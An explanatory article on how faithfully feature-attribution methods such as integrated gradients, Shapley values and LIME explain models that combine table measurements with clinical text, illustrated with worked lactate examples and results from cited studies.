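# Faithfulness of feature attribution for models that combine tables and text

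## Models that read a table and a text, and what it means to explain them faithfully

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the result, so that a doctor or a loan officer can see what pushed the score up or down. Researchers first developed these methods for inputs of one kind, such as images, sentences or spreadsheet rows, but many real records combine several kinds. A crowdfunding proposal has a funding goal, a currency and a paragraph pitching the project, and a hospital record has blood pressures and nurses' notes. Each kind of input is called a modality, and an explanation of a model that takes in both tables and text must put a blood pressure and a word on the same scale. The explanation is faithful if its numbers match what the model computed.

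Many of the research examples come from intensive care, partly because researchers can easily get access to MIMIC-III, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) took 21,139 admissions from it and trained models to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, using only data from the first 48 hours. The input is the admission notes and 13 measurements, including heart rate, oxygen saturation, glucose and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness that runs from 3 to 15. In one of their sample records, the heart rate moves between 70 and 79 and the coma score stays at 11. The note describes a 78-year-old man with altered mental status who occasionally follows simple commands. Because the coma score appears in both the measurements and the note,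 it is not obvious which of them should get the credit if the model uses it.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

A neural network calculates with numbers, so the text must first be converted. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Training adjusts these numbers until they are useful for prediction. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, a mechanism called attention revises each token's embedding based on the others, so "pain" after "denies" gets different numbers from "pain" alone. Many clinical models then reduce the whole note to one embedding, often of 768 numbers.

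A network can take table values as they are or convert them to embeddings. A category such as a ward or a blood group gets its embedding from a look-up table, as a word does. For a series of hourly measurements, developers often use an LSTM, a network that processes the hours in order and carries a running summary from each hour to the next.

At the far end the network produces a single score, the logit, which can be any number from very negative to very positive. A fixed formula turns the logit z into a probability:

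p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 means a probability of one half. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, but the probability changes by very different amounts depending on its starting value. This is one reason attribution methods often work on the logit.

### Where the table and the text can interact

In the simplest design, developers train one model on the table and another on the text, then average the two predictions with fixed weights. The table and the text cannot interact in such a weighted ensemble, so a raised lactate adds the same amount to the averaged score whatever the notes contain. Shi, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multimodal AutoML for Tabular Data with Text Fields*, identify this as the weakness of averaging single-modality models.

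A stacked ensemble replaces the average with a third model. This meta-model takes both predictions and the original table columns as input, so it can give the text prediction more weight for a patient with raised lactate than for one without. But it receives only a finished prediction from the text, so it cannot distinguish two notes with the same text score, and no column can interact with a particular word. On the 18 business datasets that Shi and colleagues assembled in 2021, stacking did best, with an average AUROC of 0.902 on yes-or-no tasks against 0.886 for weighted averaging. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The ensembles in the study also contained a network that took both the table and the text as input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction.

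Another approach keeps the table's original columns and adds the text as extra numeric columns, one for each number in its embedding. *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text* (Mráz, Das and colleagues, 2025) tried several embeddings and reported that adding text improved accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, though no embedding was best on all of them. This approach lets the original columns and the text interact freely, but with sentence embeddings, the text's share of an attribution is assigned to columns that people can't interpret.

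Serialisation instead writes the table out as text. The record becomes a list of lines such as "Heart Rate: 92 bpm", followed by the note, and one language model processes the whole sequence. Attention links every token to the others in each layer, so a single measurement can interact with a single word. Ravichandran and colleagues used this approach to predict death in intensive care and reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.90 for a model with separate encoders. Some of that gap probably comes from the newer language model rather than from serialisation, since their ModernBERT scored 0.87 on the notes alone, where the older text encoder scored 0.83.

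*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) found nearly the opposite for heart-failure patients in a French hospital. Large language models predicted death poorly. They did best on text-only prompts and behaved inconsistently when structured data was added, while networks trained to fuse the two modalities performed better. The results can be reconciled because Ravichandran and colleagues trained their models on thousands of serialised records, whereas the French comparison relied on prompting. Serialisation allows cells and words to interact, but a model may still handle the numbers badly.

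Late fusion encodes each modality separately and joins the results near the output. Deznabi, Iyyer and Fiterau (2021) used it in *Predicting in-hospital mortality by combining clinical notes with time-series data*. An LSTM summarised 17 hourly variables, and a clinical language model embedded each note. The network then concatenated the average note embedding with the LSTM's summary, and one final layer turned the result into a prediction. The combined model's AUROC was 0.899, compared with 0.875 for the notes alone and 0.835 for the hourly variables alone.

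A single layer of this kind is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum over a joined list splits into two parts:

z = (score from the text) + (score from the table) + constant

So on the logit scale this network is as additive as a weighted ensemble, although it looks and performs like a properly multimodal model. Adding a hidden layer with a nonlinear function between the join and the output makes interaction possible. Whether a "late fusion" model can represent interaction therefore depends on what comes after the join.

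Gating is a form of late fusion that lets one modality scale the other. In *How to Leverage Multimodal EHR Data for Better Medical Predictions?* (Yang and Wu, 2021), the network computes a single number, the gate, from the note embedding and the measurement embedding together. It multiplies the measurement embedding by the gate and adds a transformed version of the result to the note embedding. The note can therefore increase or decrease the influence of the measurements, but only of all of them together. The word "unresponsive" cannot interact directly with the lactate value, because the network has already summarized each modality in an embedding.

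Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, uses a finer gate with one value for each position in the embedding:

fused = g × (table embedding) + (1 − g) × (text embedding)

The paper calls this cross-modal attention, but the formula is a gate. On 74,822 intensive-care stays, with lactate among the inputs, adding radiology reports raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.786. The reports alone gave an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. One would expect an interaction between the text and the other inputs to produce this pattern, though the experiment did not test for one directly.

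Cross-attention in the strict sense works at the level of single cells and words. Bonnier (2024), in *Revisiting Multimodal Transformers for Tabular Data with Text Fields*, gives every table cell and every token a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. The network compares each item's query with the keys of all items in both modalities, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values. In a dataset of clothing reviews, the representation of the cell "jackets" can include information from the words "flattering" and "cozy" as well as from the other columns, in every layer. The model finally averages one logit from its table side and one from its text side. This resembles a weighted ensemble, except that each logit already depends on both the table and the text.

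These designs can reach similar accuracy and still need different explanations. In *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, Burton and Al Moubayed (2023) found that the method of combining text and table considerably changes which features rank as most important.

### Attributions and baselines

An attribution is a number given to one input feature for its part in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general form. A model f maps an input x with d features to a single score, usually the logit, and the method returns d numbers that divide the credit for that score among the features. Most methods of interest here are post hoc, meaning they run after training and leave the model unchanged.

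Attribution scores are relative to a baseline, the reference input x′. If a lactate of 4 raised the risk, it did so relative to the baseline's lactate. Most additive methods divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. For a table, the baseline might be all zeros, the average patient, or a patient drawn at random from the training data, and the scores mean something different in each case. A lactate of zero does not occur in a living patient, so an all-zero baseline compares the patient with a case outside the model's training data. For text, the usual choice is a neutral stand-in token, and it is much less clear what an "average" word would be. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask authors to report the baseline along with the scores.

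Explaining a record that combines a table and text involves more choices. In *A Multimodal Transformer*, Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022) explained their mortality model with two methods. They scored the words with integrated gradients, which follows the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input, and the measurements with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of adding features. They also computed the word scores on their notes model rather than on the fused network. Each set of scores may be informative, but comparing the two can't show whether a word mattered more than a heart rate.

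### Faithful, plausible, true

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

An explanation can be useful and look plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the important words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they make better decisions about when to trust the model. The highlights look plausible when the model is right, but they are completely unfaithful because they have nothing to do with how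 the model calculated its answer.

A real model illustrates the reverse case. Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, trained an LSTM on intensive-care measurements and noticed that height and weight were often missing and replaced with default values. Their medical expert confirmed that neither has a bearing on the outcome, yet when they retrained without both, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78. This is only indirect evidence that the first model used height and weight, because the retrained network is a different model. Still, an explanation that credited them could well be faithful to the first model, even though most clinicians would think it absurd. The researchers suggest that staff may weigh a patient repeatedly to monitor fluid balance, so recorded weight could carry a signal after all.

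Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right therefore does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparing explanations with words that people have marked as "correct". They also reject user performance as a measure, and the punctuation example shows why. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

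Classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful is not very useful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there is always some input where it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted faithfulness judged by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. That work is unfinished. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can change with the task and the model.

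An attribution can also be faithful to a model without being true of the world. Sarpong and Commey contrast attribution with a causal effect, which is what would happen if someone intervened on the feature itself. Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) mention a kidney model that relied heavily on the number of laboratory tests in the past month, probably because doctors order more tests for patients who are getting worse. An attribution that gives the test count a high score is faithful to this model, even though cancelling tests would not help the patients. Likewise, a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows the bad reasons behind it.

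### A worked example: lactate and one word

A model small enough to write on one line makes the difficulty with mixed inputs concrete. The numbers are invented. Let a = 1 if the patient's lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation to the tissues, is raised, and a = 0 otherwise. Let w = 1 if the note says "unresponsive", and w = 0 if it does not. The logit for death is

z = −3 + 1a + 0.5w + 2aw

| Lactate raised (a) | Note says "unresponsive" (w) | Logit z | Probability of death |
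|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |

Either sign alone raises the risk only a little, since an unresponsive patient may be sedated and lactate can rise temporarily. The two signs together raise the probability from 0.047 to 0.622.

The logit is 3.5 higher for the patient with both signs than for the baseline patient, who has neither. Lactate alone adds 1 and the word alone adds 0.5. The remaining 2 comes from the term 2aw, which is zero unless both signs are present, so it belongs to neither the table nor the text alone. A model whose logit is a table score plus a text score, like the single-layer concatenation above, cannot contain such a term. If it matched the first three rows, it would have to give −1.5 in the fourth, a probability of 0.182. Models that use serialisation or cross-attention can represent the term.

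Heat maps over an input usually rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of the input contribute independently. Here lactate and the word do not, so an attribution that gives each a single number has to assign the 2 by some rule that the model's formula does not supply.

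## Attribution from gradients

A neural network consists of differentiable arithmetic, so software can compute how steeply the logit rises or falls with each number in the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all these slopes in one backward pass. Gradient-based attribution turns the slopes into scores. It is fast but needs access to the model's internals, and its several variants divide the credit for an interaction differently.

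### The gradient, and gradient times input

The plain gradient scores feature i with the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, the change in the logit per unit of change in that feature when everything else stays fixed. In the lactate example, z = −3 + 1a + 0.5w + 2aw, so the derivatives are

∂z/∂a = 1 + 2w and ∂z/∂w = 0.5 + 2a

For the patient with both signs, they equal 3 and 2.5. The calculation treats a and w as numbers that can take any value between 0 and 1, although a note either contains the word "unresponsive" or doesn't.

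A slope doesn't account for the size of the feature's value. Gradient times input multiplies the two, x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, just as people usually multiply a linear model's coefficients by the feature values to get each feature's contribution. Here both values are 1, so the scores stay at 3 and 2.5. They add up to 5.5, but the patient's logit is only 3.5 above the baseline. The excess of 2 is the interaction term, which both scores include in full because losing either sign would remove all of it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this method implicitly uses a baseline of zero for every feature.

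Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. This problem, called saturation, also occurs when a curve only nearly flattens. For the smooth curve 1 − e^(−5x), Sarpong and Commey calculate a gradient of 0.034 at x = 1, where the output has risen by 0.993. If a model's risk score climbs with lactate and then levels off, the sickest patients get the smallest gradients for lactate.

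Duplicate information can also make the gradient zero for inputs that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output stops changing once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and deleting either input alone doesn't change the output. A coma score in the table and "unresponsive" in the note could duplicate each other in this way.

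### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect the slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x, rather than at the input alone:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the real record at α = 1. In between, every feature has moved a fraction α of the way from its baseline value to its real value. The integral is the feature's average slope along this path, and the factor in front is the difference between its real and baseline values. In the lactate example, both a and w equal α along the path. The slope for lactate is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and the slope for the word is 0.5 + 2α, which averages 1.5. The scores are therefore 2 and 1.5, which sum to 3.5. Each feature receives its own effect plus half of the interaction.

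The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If g(α) is the logit at point α, then by the chain rule the slope of g is the sum over all features of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this slope from 0 to 1 gives both f(x) − f(x′) and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points on the path. Evaluating the slope at the end of each step gives these values for the example:

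| Steps (m) | Lactate | "Unresponsive" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 1.52 | 3.54 |
| Exact integral | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With one step and a zero baseline, the method is simply gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the two numbers and add steps if they disagree. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, express the discrepancy as a fraction:

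error = |sum of scores − (f(x) − f(x′))| / |f(x) − f(x′)|

Their model, built on the language model RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text conveys agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The error barely shrank after about 300 steps.

This check tests only the arithmetic, so scores of 3.5 for lactate and 0 for the word would also pass. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines, and the one with the smallest summation error did worst on both of their faithfulness measures, which track how far the prediction moves after deleting the top-ranked words or keeping only those words.

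Completeness also doesn't determine which path to use. If lactate changes first and the word second, lactate gets 1 and the word gets 2.5, which again sum to 3.5. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values, but they concede that a different principle can be just as reasonable. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values, which average over orders of adding features, give each input half.

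The choice between logit and probability matters more for integrated gradients than for plain gradients. The slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit. That factor is the same for every feature at any one point, so it cannot change their ranking there, but it varies along the integration path and gives some stretches more weight than others. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that switching to probabilities changed the results of integrated gradients but made little difference to the simpler gradient methods.

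### DeepLIFT and expected gradients

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT uses finite differences instead of gradients. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records how much each internal unit changes between the two. For a nonlinear unit with one input, its Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input. Multiplying these ratios backwards through the layers gives scores that sum to the total change in output. In the flat example above, the output rises by 1 while x rises by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and x receives a score of 1, even though its gradient is zero.

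DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took 0.05 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients, but did consistently worse on their faithfulness measures. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approximates integrated gradients in networks of linear layers and simple monotone functions, but Sarpong and Commey list concatenation, skip connections and attention among the operations that break this correspondence. A transformer that fuses a table with a note may contain all three, so DeepLIFT has less theoretical support there. The Rescale rule also handles one input at a time, so it doesn't determine how to split credit between the inputs to a product such as aw, or to the gates described earlier.

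Researchers also disagree about whether DeepLIFT scores depend only on the function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs but different DeepLIFT scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accepts their conclusion that the scores depend on more than the function, whereas Sarpong and Commey treat the answer as conditional on the rule used.

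Expected gradients replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with many. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) defines it as the average of integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. In practice, the software draws a random training record and a random α for each gradient it computes. The scores sum to the difference between this patient's logit and the average logit of the baseline patients.

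Averaging over sampled patients can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the sampled patients have neither raised lactate nor the word, and half have raised lactate only. Against the first group, lactate scores 2 and the word scores 1.5. Against the second, lactate scores 0, since it doesn't differ, and the word scores 2.5. The averages are 1 for lactate and 2 for the word, so the word now outranks lactate although the model and the patient are unchanged.

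The sampled baseline makes less sense for a note, because it would mean interpolating between the seventh token of this patient's note and the seventh token of someone else's, which have no particular relation.

### From embedding gradients to word scores

A table column holding one number gets one gradient, while a word gets one for each number in its embedding, perhaps 768, which the method must reduce to one score. Integrated gradients and gradient times input first multiply each gradient by a distance, which puts every product on the logit scale. Adding the products preserves both the sign and the total.

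The alternative is to take a norm, which measures the length of the list. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Both discard the sign, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the predicted risk. They can also exaggerate a word's importance relative to a table column. Suppose a word has three dimensions that contribute +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1 to the logit. The contributions sum to 0.2, but their L1 norm is 0.8. A table column that contributes 0.2 has an L1 norm of 0.2, so the L1 norm makes the word look four times as important as a column with the same net effect.

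Even so, gradient norms can be better at finding the words that matter. Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into movie reviews and online comments so that these tokens alone determined the label, and confirmed that the models had learned the rule. They measured what fraction of the top-ranked tokens were the inserted ones. On BERT, an early transformer language model, the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored between 0.87 and 1.00 across nine tests. Averaging the raw gradients scored at most 0.46, and gradient times input at most 0.59.

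The failure of the plain average is unsurprising. The average measures how the logit would respond if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, and replacing one word with another never changes the embedding that way.

The methods ranked differently on an LSTM. Gradient times input found every planted single token, while the L2 norm was right only about half the time on most of the two-token rules. That LSTM processed text rather than vital signs, but many clinical models pair an LSTM for measurements with a BERT-like encoder for notes, so it would be risky to assume that one formula works equally well on both.

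The choice of formula can greatly change an explanation. In one movie review that Bastings and colleagues show, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input, and one in between from integrated gradients.

Token scores also need to be combined into units that people can read. Aghababaei and colleagues' tokenizer split "unmotivated" into three pieces, so they added the pieces' scores. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, added scores across whole sentences. Additive scores can be combined this way without changing the total. Negation is harder to handle. In a sentence about people who "are not lazy", most of the credit fell on "not", so Aghababaei and colleagues also summed scores over groups of grammatically linked words. The same approach would suit a phrase like "no chest pain". For display, Aghababaei and colleagues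 then hid scores that were below average or whose sign opposed the overall prediction. This makes a text easier to read, but the highlighted words no longer account for the whole score.

### Attention weights on the text side

Many explanations of text models use attention weights instead of gradients. These weights set how much each token draws on the others. The model already computes them, one number per pair of tokens, and using them doesn't require choosing a baseline or reducing 768 slopes to a score. They are also easy to average into a heat map for a clinician's screen.

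Unlike a gradient, an attention weight describes a step inside the network rather than the effect on the output. A token can receive a large weight and still contribute little, because later layers may not use the information it passed on. In an LSTM with attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, an input token can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same prediction. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers to trace information back to the input, but it still leaves out what the network does with that information.

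Attention weights have no sign, and each set sums to one. If a fused model processes the note with attention and the measurements with an LSTM, the weights over the note's words sum to one even when the final layer does not use the note. The weights may rank the words, but they can't show how much the words mattered compared with a measurement such as blood pressure.

In recent results, neither gradient nor attention scores are consistently more faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared the two on seven language models. For French text with the LFM2 model, gradient scores reached 73.4% on the paper's faithfulness measure, compared with 59.6% for attention. For German text with Qwen, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7% compared with 80.4% for gradients.

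### Units and standardised columns

The raw gradient of a column depends on its unit. A lactate of 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL, so the gradient per mmol/L is about nine times the gradient per mg/dL for the same patient. A ranking of columns by raw gradient therefore depends partly on the choice of units, and comparing a column's gradient with the gradient of an embedding, which has no unit, means very little. Multiplying the gradient by the column's value cancels the unit.

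Developers often standardise each column before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which turns the average patient into a row of zeros. This changes the baseline for gradient times input from a heart rate and lactate of zero to the average patient's values. A patient with an exactly average heart rate therefore gets a score of zero for it, however sensitive the model's output is to heart rate.

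Integrated gradients gives the same scores in either form if the baseline describes the same patient, which a default baseline may not do. PyTorch Tabular's *Explainability/Interpretablity*, the guide to a software library for neural networks on tables, gives zero as the usual baseline if the user doesn't supply one. Zero can describe an average patient or an impossible one, depending on how the columns were prepared. The library can also draw baselines from the training data, and does so by default for its version of expected gradients.

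### A baseline for the note and one for the table

For text, the three common baselines are an all-zero embedding, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mask token that some language models learn to replace with a suitable word. Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledged that no real text corresponds to this input.

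*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a real word, whereas the model is trained to accept a mask in place of any word. Bastings and colleagues' results mostly support this choice. On BERT, changing the baseline from zeros to the mask raised the score for single planted tokens in long reviews from 0.59 to 0.99. With zeros, integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the two methods are identical for networks whose output scales in proportion to their input, but BERT does not strictly meet that condition.

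Aghababaei and colleagues found the reverse in 2025. On their RoBERTa model, the mask was consistently the worst of four baselines, by a small margin, and they chose zeros. This does not clearly contradict the earlier result, because the models, tasks and tests differ. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a language model to a particular task, usually involves no mask tokens, so what the model learned about them may fade.

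A second argument for the mask is that it can give an output near zero, which many researchers want at the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured an output of 0.07 for a text of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens, but with a single token the outputs were almost equal, at 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding. A near-zero output makes sense for a rating scale on which zero is neutral, but not for a death logit, where zero means a 50% risk. If one patient in ten dies, an uninformed model should give a logit of about −2.2.

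Most large language models generate text token by token and never learn a mask. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tried integrated gradients on such a model with a zero baseline and found that it distorted the scores, since part of the path runs through inputs unlike anything in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this with a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens at every position, so its mask represents missing information. No baseline does this for an ordinary serialised record in an ordinary language model.

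Choosing a baseline is also a problem for tables. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) observes that a patient whose features contain no information makes little sense, and uses the average patient as the baseline instead. In intensive care, the average patient is seriously ill. A lactate of 2.5 would get a score of zero against an average of 2.5, but a positive score against a healthy value of 1 if the model's predicted risk rises with lactate.

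*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) favours a healthy version of the same patient as the baseline, with only the diseased features changed. Integrated gradients then gives nonzero scores only to those features, and the paper reports that attributions got worse as the baseline moved from this ideal towards zeros. However, the result follows from the formula, because a feature equal to its baseline always scores zero, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the healthy values.

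Combining a table with text creates a mixed baseline of average or healthy measurements and a blank note. The table's scores then measure differences from another patient, while the text's scores measure differences from having no text. A routine note can therefore receive credit simply for being present, while a routine blood pressure receives none. Averaging over baselines, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as one of the main remedies for arbitrary choices, makes the table's scores less dependent on one reference patient, but the mismatch remains if the note's baseline stays blank. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by deciding what to measure differences against, which for a mixed record requires separate decisions for the table and the text.

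### Inputs and models without a slope

The path from "surgical ward" to "cardiac ward" passes through points between their embeddings that match no category and never occurred in training. Integrated gradients still returns numbers, which PyTorch Tabular combines into one score per column for an embedded category. The completeness check can't detect that the path included meaningless points. Text has the same problem, since the points between the embeddings of "unresponsive" and a mask token don't correspond to words.

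When a table is serialised as text, gradients no longer describe small changes in its measurements. The network represents the "92" in "Heart Rate: 92 bpm" as an embedding of the number or of its digits, so the gradient describes small movements of that embedding rather than a slight rise in heart rate, such as from 92 to 93. A normal value can still serve as the baseline if "75" is written in the same place, but the path between the two does not pass through the heart rates from 76 to 91.

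Boosted trees have no useful gradient. They add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which compares columns with thresholds. If a tree adds 0.8 to the logit whenever lactate exceeds 2, the slope is zero on both sides of 2 and undefined at 2. A plain gradient would give lactate an attribution of zero for nearly every patient, however much the model relied on it.

A pipeline may use a language model to turn the note into numeric columns and boosted trees to make the prediction. Backpropagation from the final score then stops at the trees. Developers can compute gradients for one of the language model's own scores, but those would explain that score rather than the pipeline's prediction. Integrated gradients can be applied to a weighted average of neural networks, where the result is the same weighted average of the networks' attributions if they all use the same baseline and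 output scale. For trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the tree structure without gradients. TreeSHAP can score the lactate column and each embedding column, but not the words behind the embeddings.

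## Attribution from removing inputs

Another family of methods removes parts of the input and measures how much the logit changes. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work on boosted trees and on models that a hospital can query but not inspect. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 such methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model output they examine, and how they turn the results into an explanation.

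A coalition is a set of features left in place while stand-ins replace all the others, and v(S) is the logit for coalition S. In the lactate example, 0 is the stand-in for both features, so the four rows of the earlier table correspond to the four coalitions. The logit v is −3 with neither feature, −2 with lactate alone, −2.5 with the word alone and 0.5 with both. A record with 13 measurements and a 200-word note, used here to compare computation, has 213 features if each word counts as one.

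### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out ablation removes one feature at a time from the full record:

score of i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

A feature's score is the drop in the logit when that feature alone is removed. Removing lactate lowers the logit from 0.5 to −2.5, so lactate scores 3. Removing the word instead lowers it to −2, so the word scores 2.5. Scoring all 213 features in the record takes 214 calls to the model, one for the full record and one for each removed feature.

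The scores equal those from gradient times input because this model's logit is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. They therefore also count the interaction twice. Adding each feature on its own to an empty record instead leaves the interaction out, giving scores of 1 for lactate and 0.5 for the word.

### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures each feature's effect when it is added last. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, average the effect over every order in which the features can be added. If lactate is added first, it raises the logit by 1 and the word then adds 2.5. If the word is added first, it raises the logit by 0.5 and lactate then adds 3. Lactate's average is 2 and the word's is 1.5, which sum to the total increase of 3.5.

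For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in the logit from adding i to S.

This is the only formula that meets four conditions. The scores must sum to v(all) − v(none), interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes v must get zero, and if v is the sum of two other functions, its scores must be the sums of theirs. Sarpong and Commey outline why no other formula meets all four. Any v can be written as a sum of pieces, each of which counts only when every feature in a particular group is present. Features outside the group must get nothing from that piece, and those inside must share it equally because they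 are interchangeable. In the lactate example, the pieces are 1 for lactate, 0.5 for the word and 2 for the pair, so lactate gets 1 + 1 and the word gets 0.5 + 1.

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition of the d features, which takes 2^d calls. The 13 measurements alone would take 8,192 calls, and the full record would take about 10^64. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

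Software can sample random feature orders instead. For each order, it starts from the empty record, adds the features one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in the logit. A hundred orders of 213 features take about 21,000 model calls. The estimates are unbiased, but halving their typical error takes four times as many orders.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model around one record with a linear formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe how it works. For a text, the software deletes random sets of words, queries the model on each shortened version, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. It then fits a weighted linear regression:

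g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if absent. The coefficient φ_i is the feature's score, an estimate of how much its presence changes the logit across records similar to this one. The regression often includes a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The user chooses how many versions to sample, and each one requires one model call.

In the lactate example, suppose the full record has a weight of 1, each record missing one feature has 0.5, and the empty record has 0.25. Without a penalty, the regression gives lactate a score of 2.33 and the word a score of 1.83, with a constant of −3.89. These add up to a logit of 0.28 for the patient, but the model's logit is 0.5. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, so its scores need not add up to the prediction.

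Covert and colleagues proved that changing the weights turns the same regression into other methods. If only the full record and the records missing one feature have nonzero weight, the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. Equal weights produce Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all coalitions and don't generally sum to the total.

KernelSHAP uses the weights that produce Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee identified:

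weight of S = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With four features, each coalition of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and each coalition of two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and full records, so the regression must match the model exactly on both. In the lactate example, this fixes the constant at −3 and the sum of the scores at 3.5. The best fit to the two remaining rows then gives scores of 2 and 1.5.

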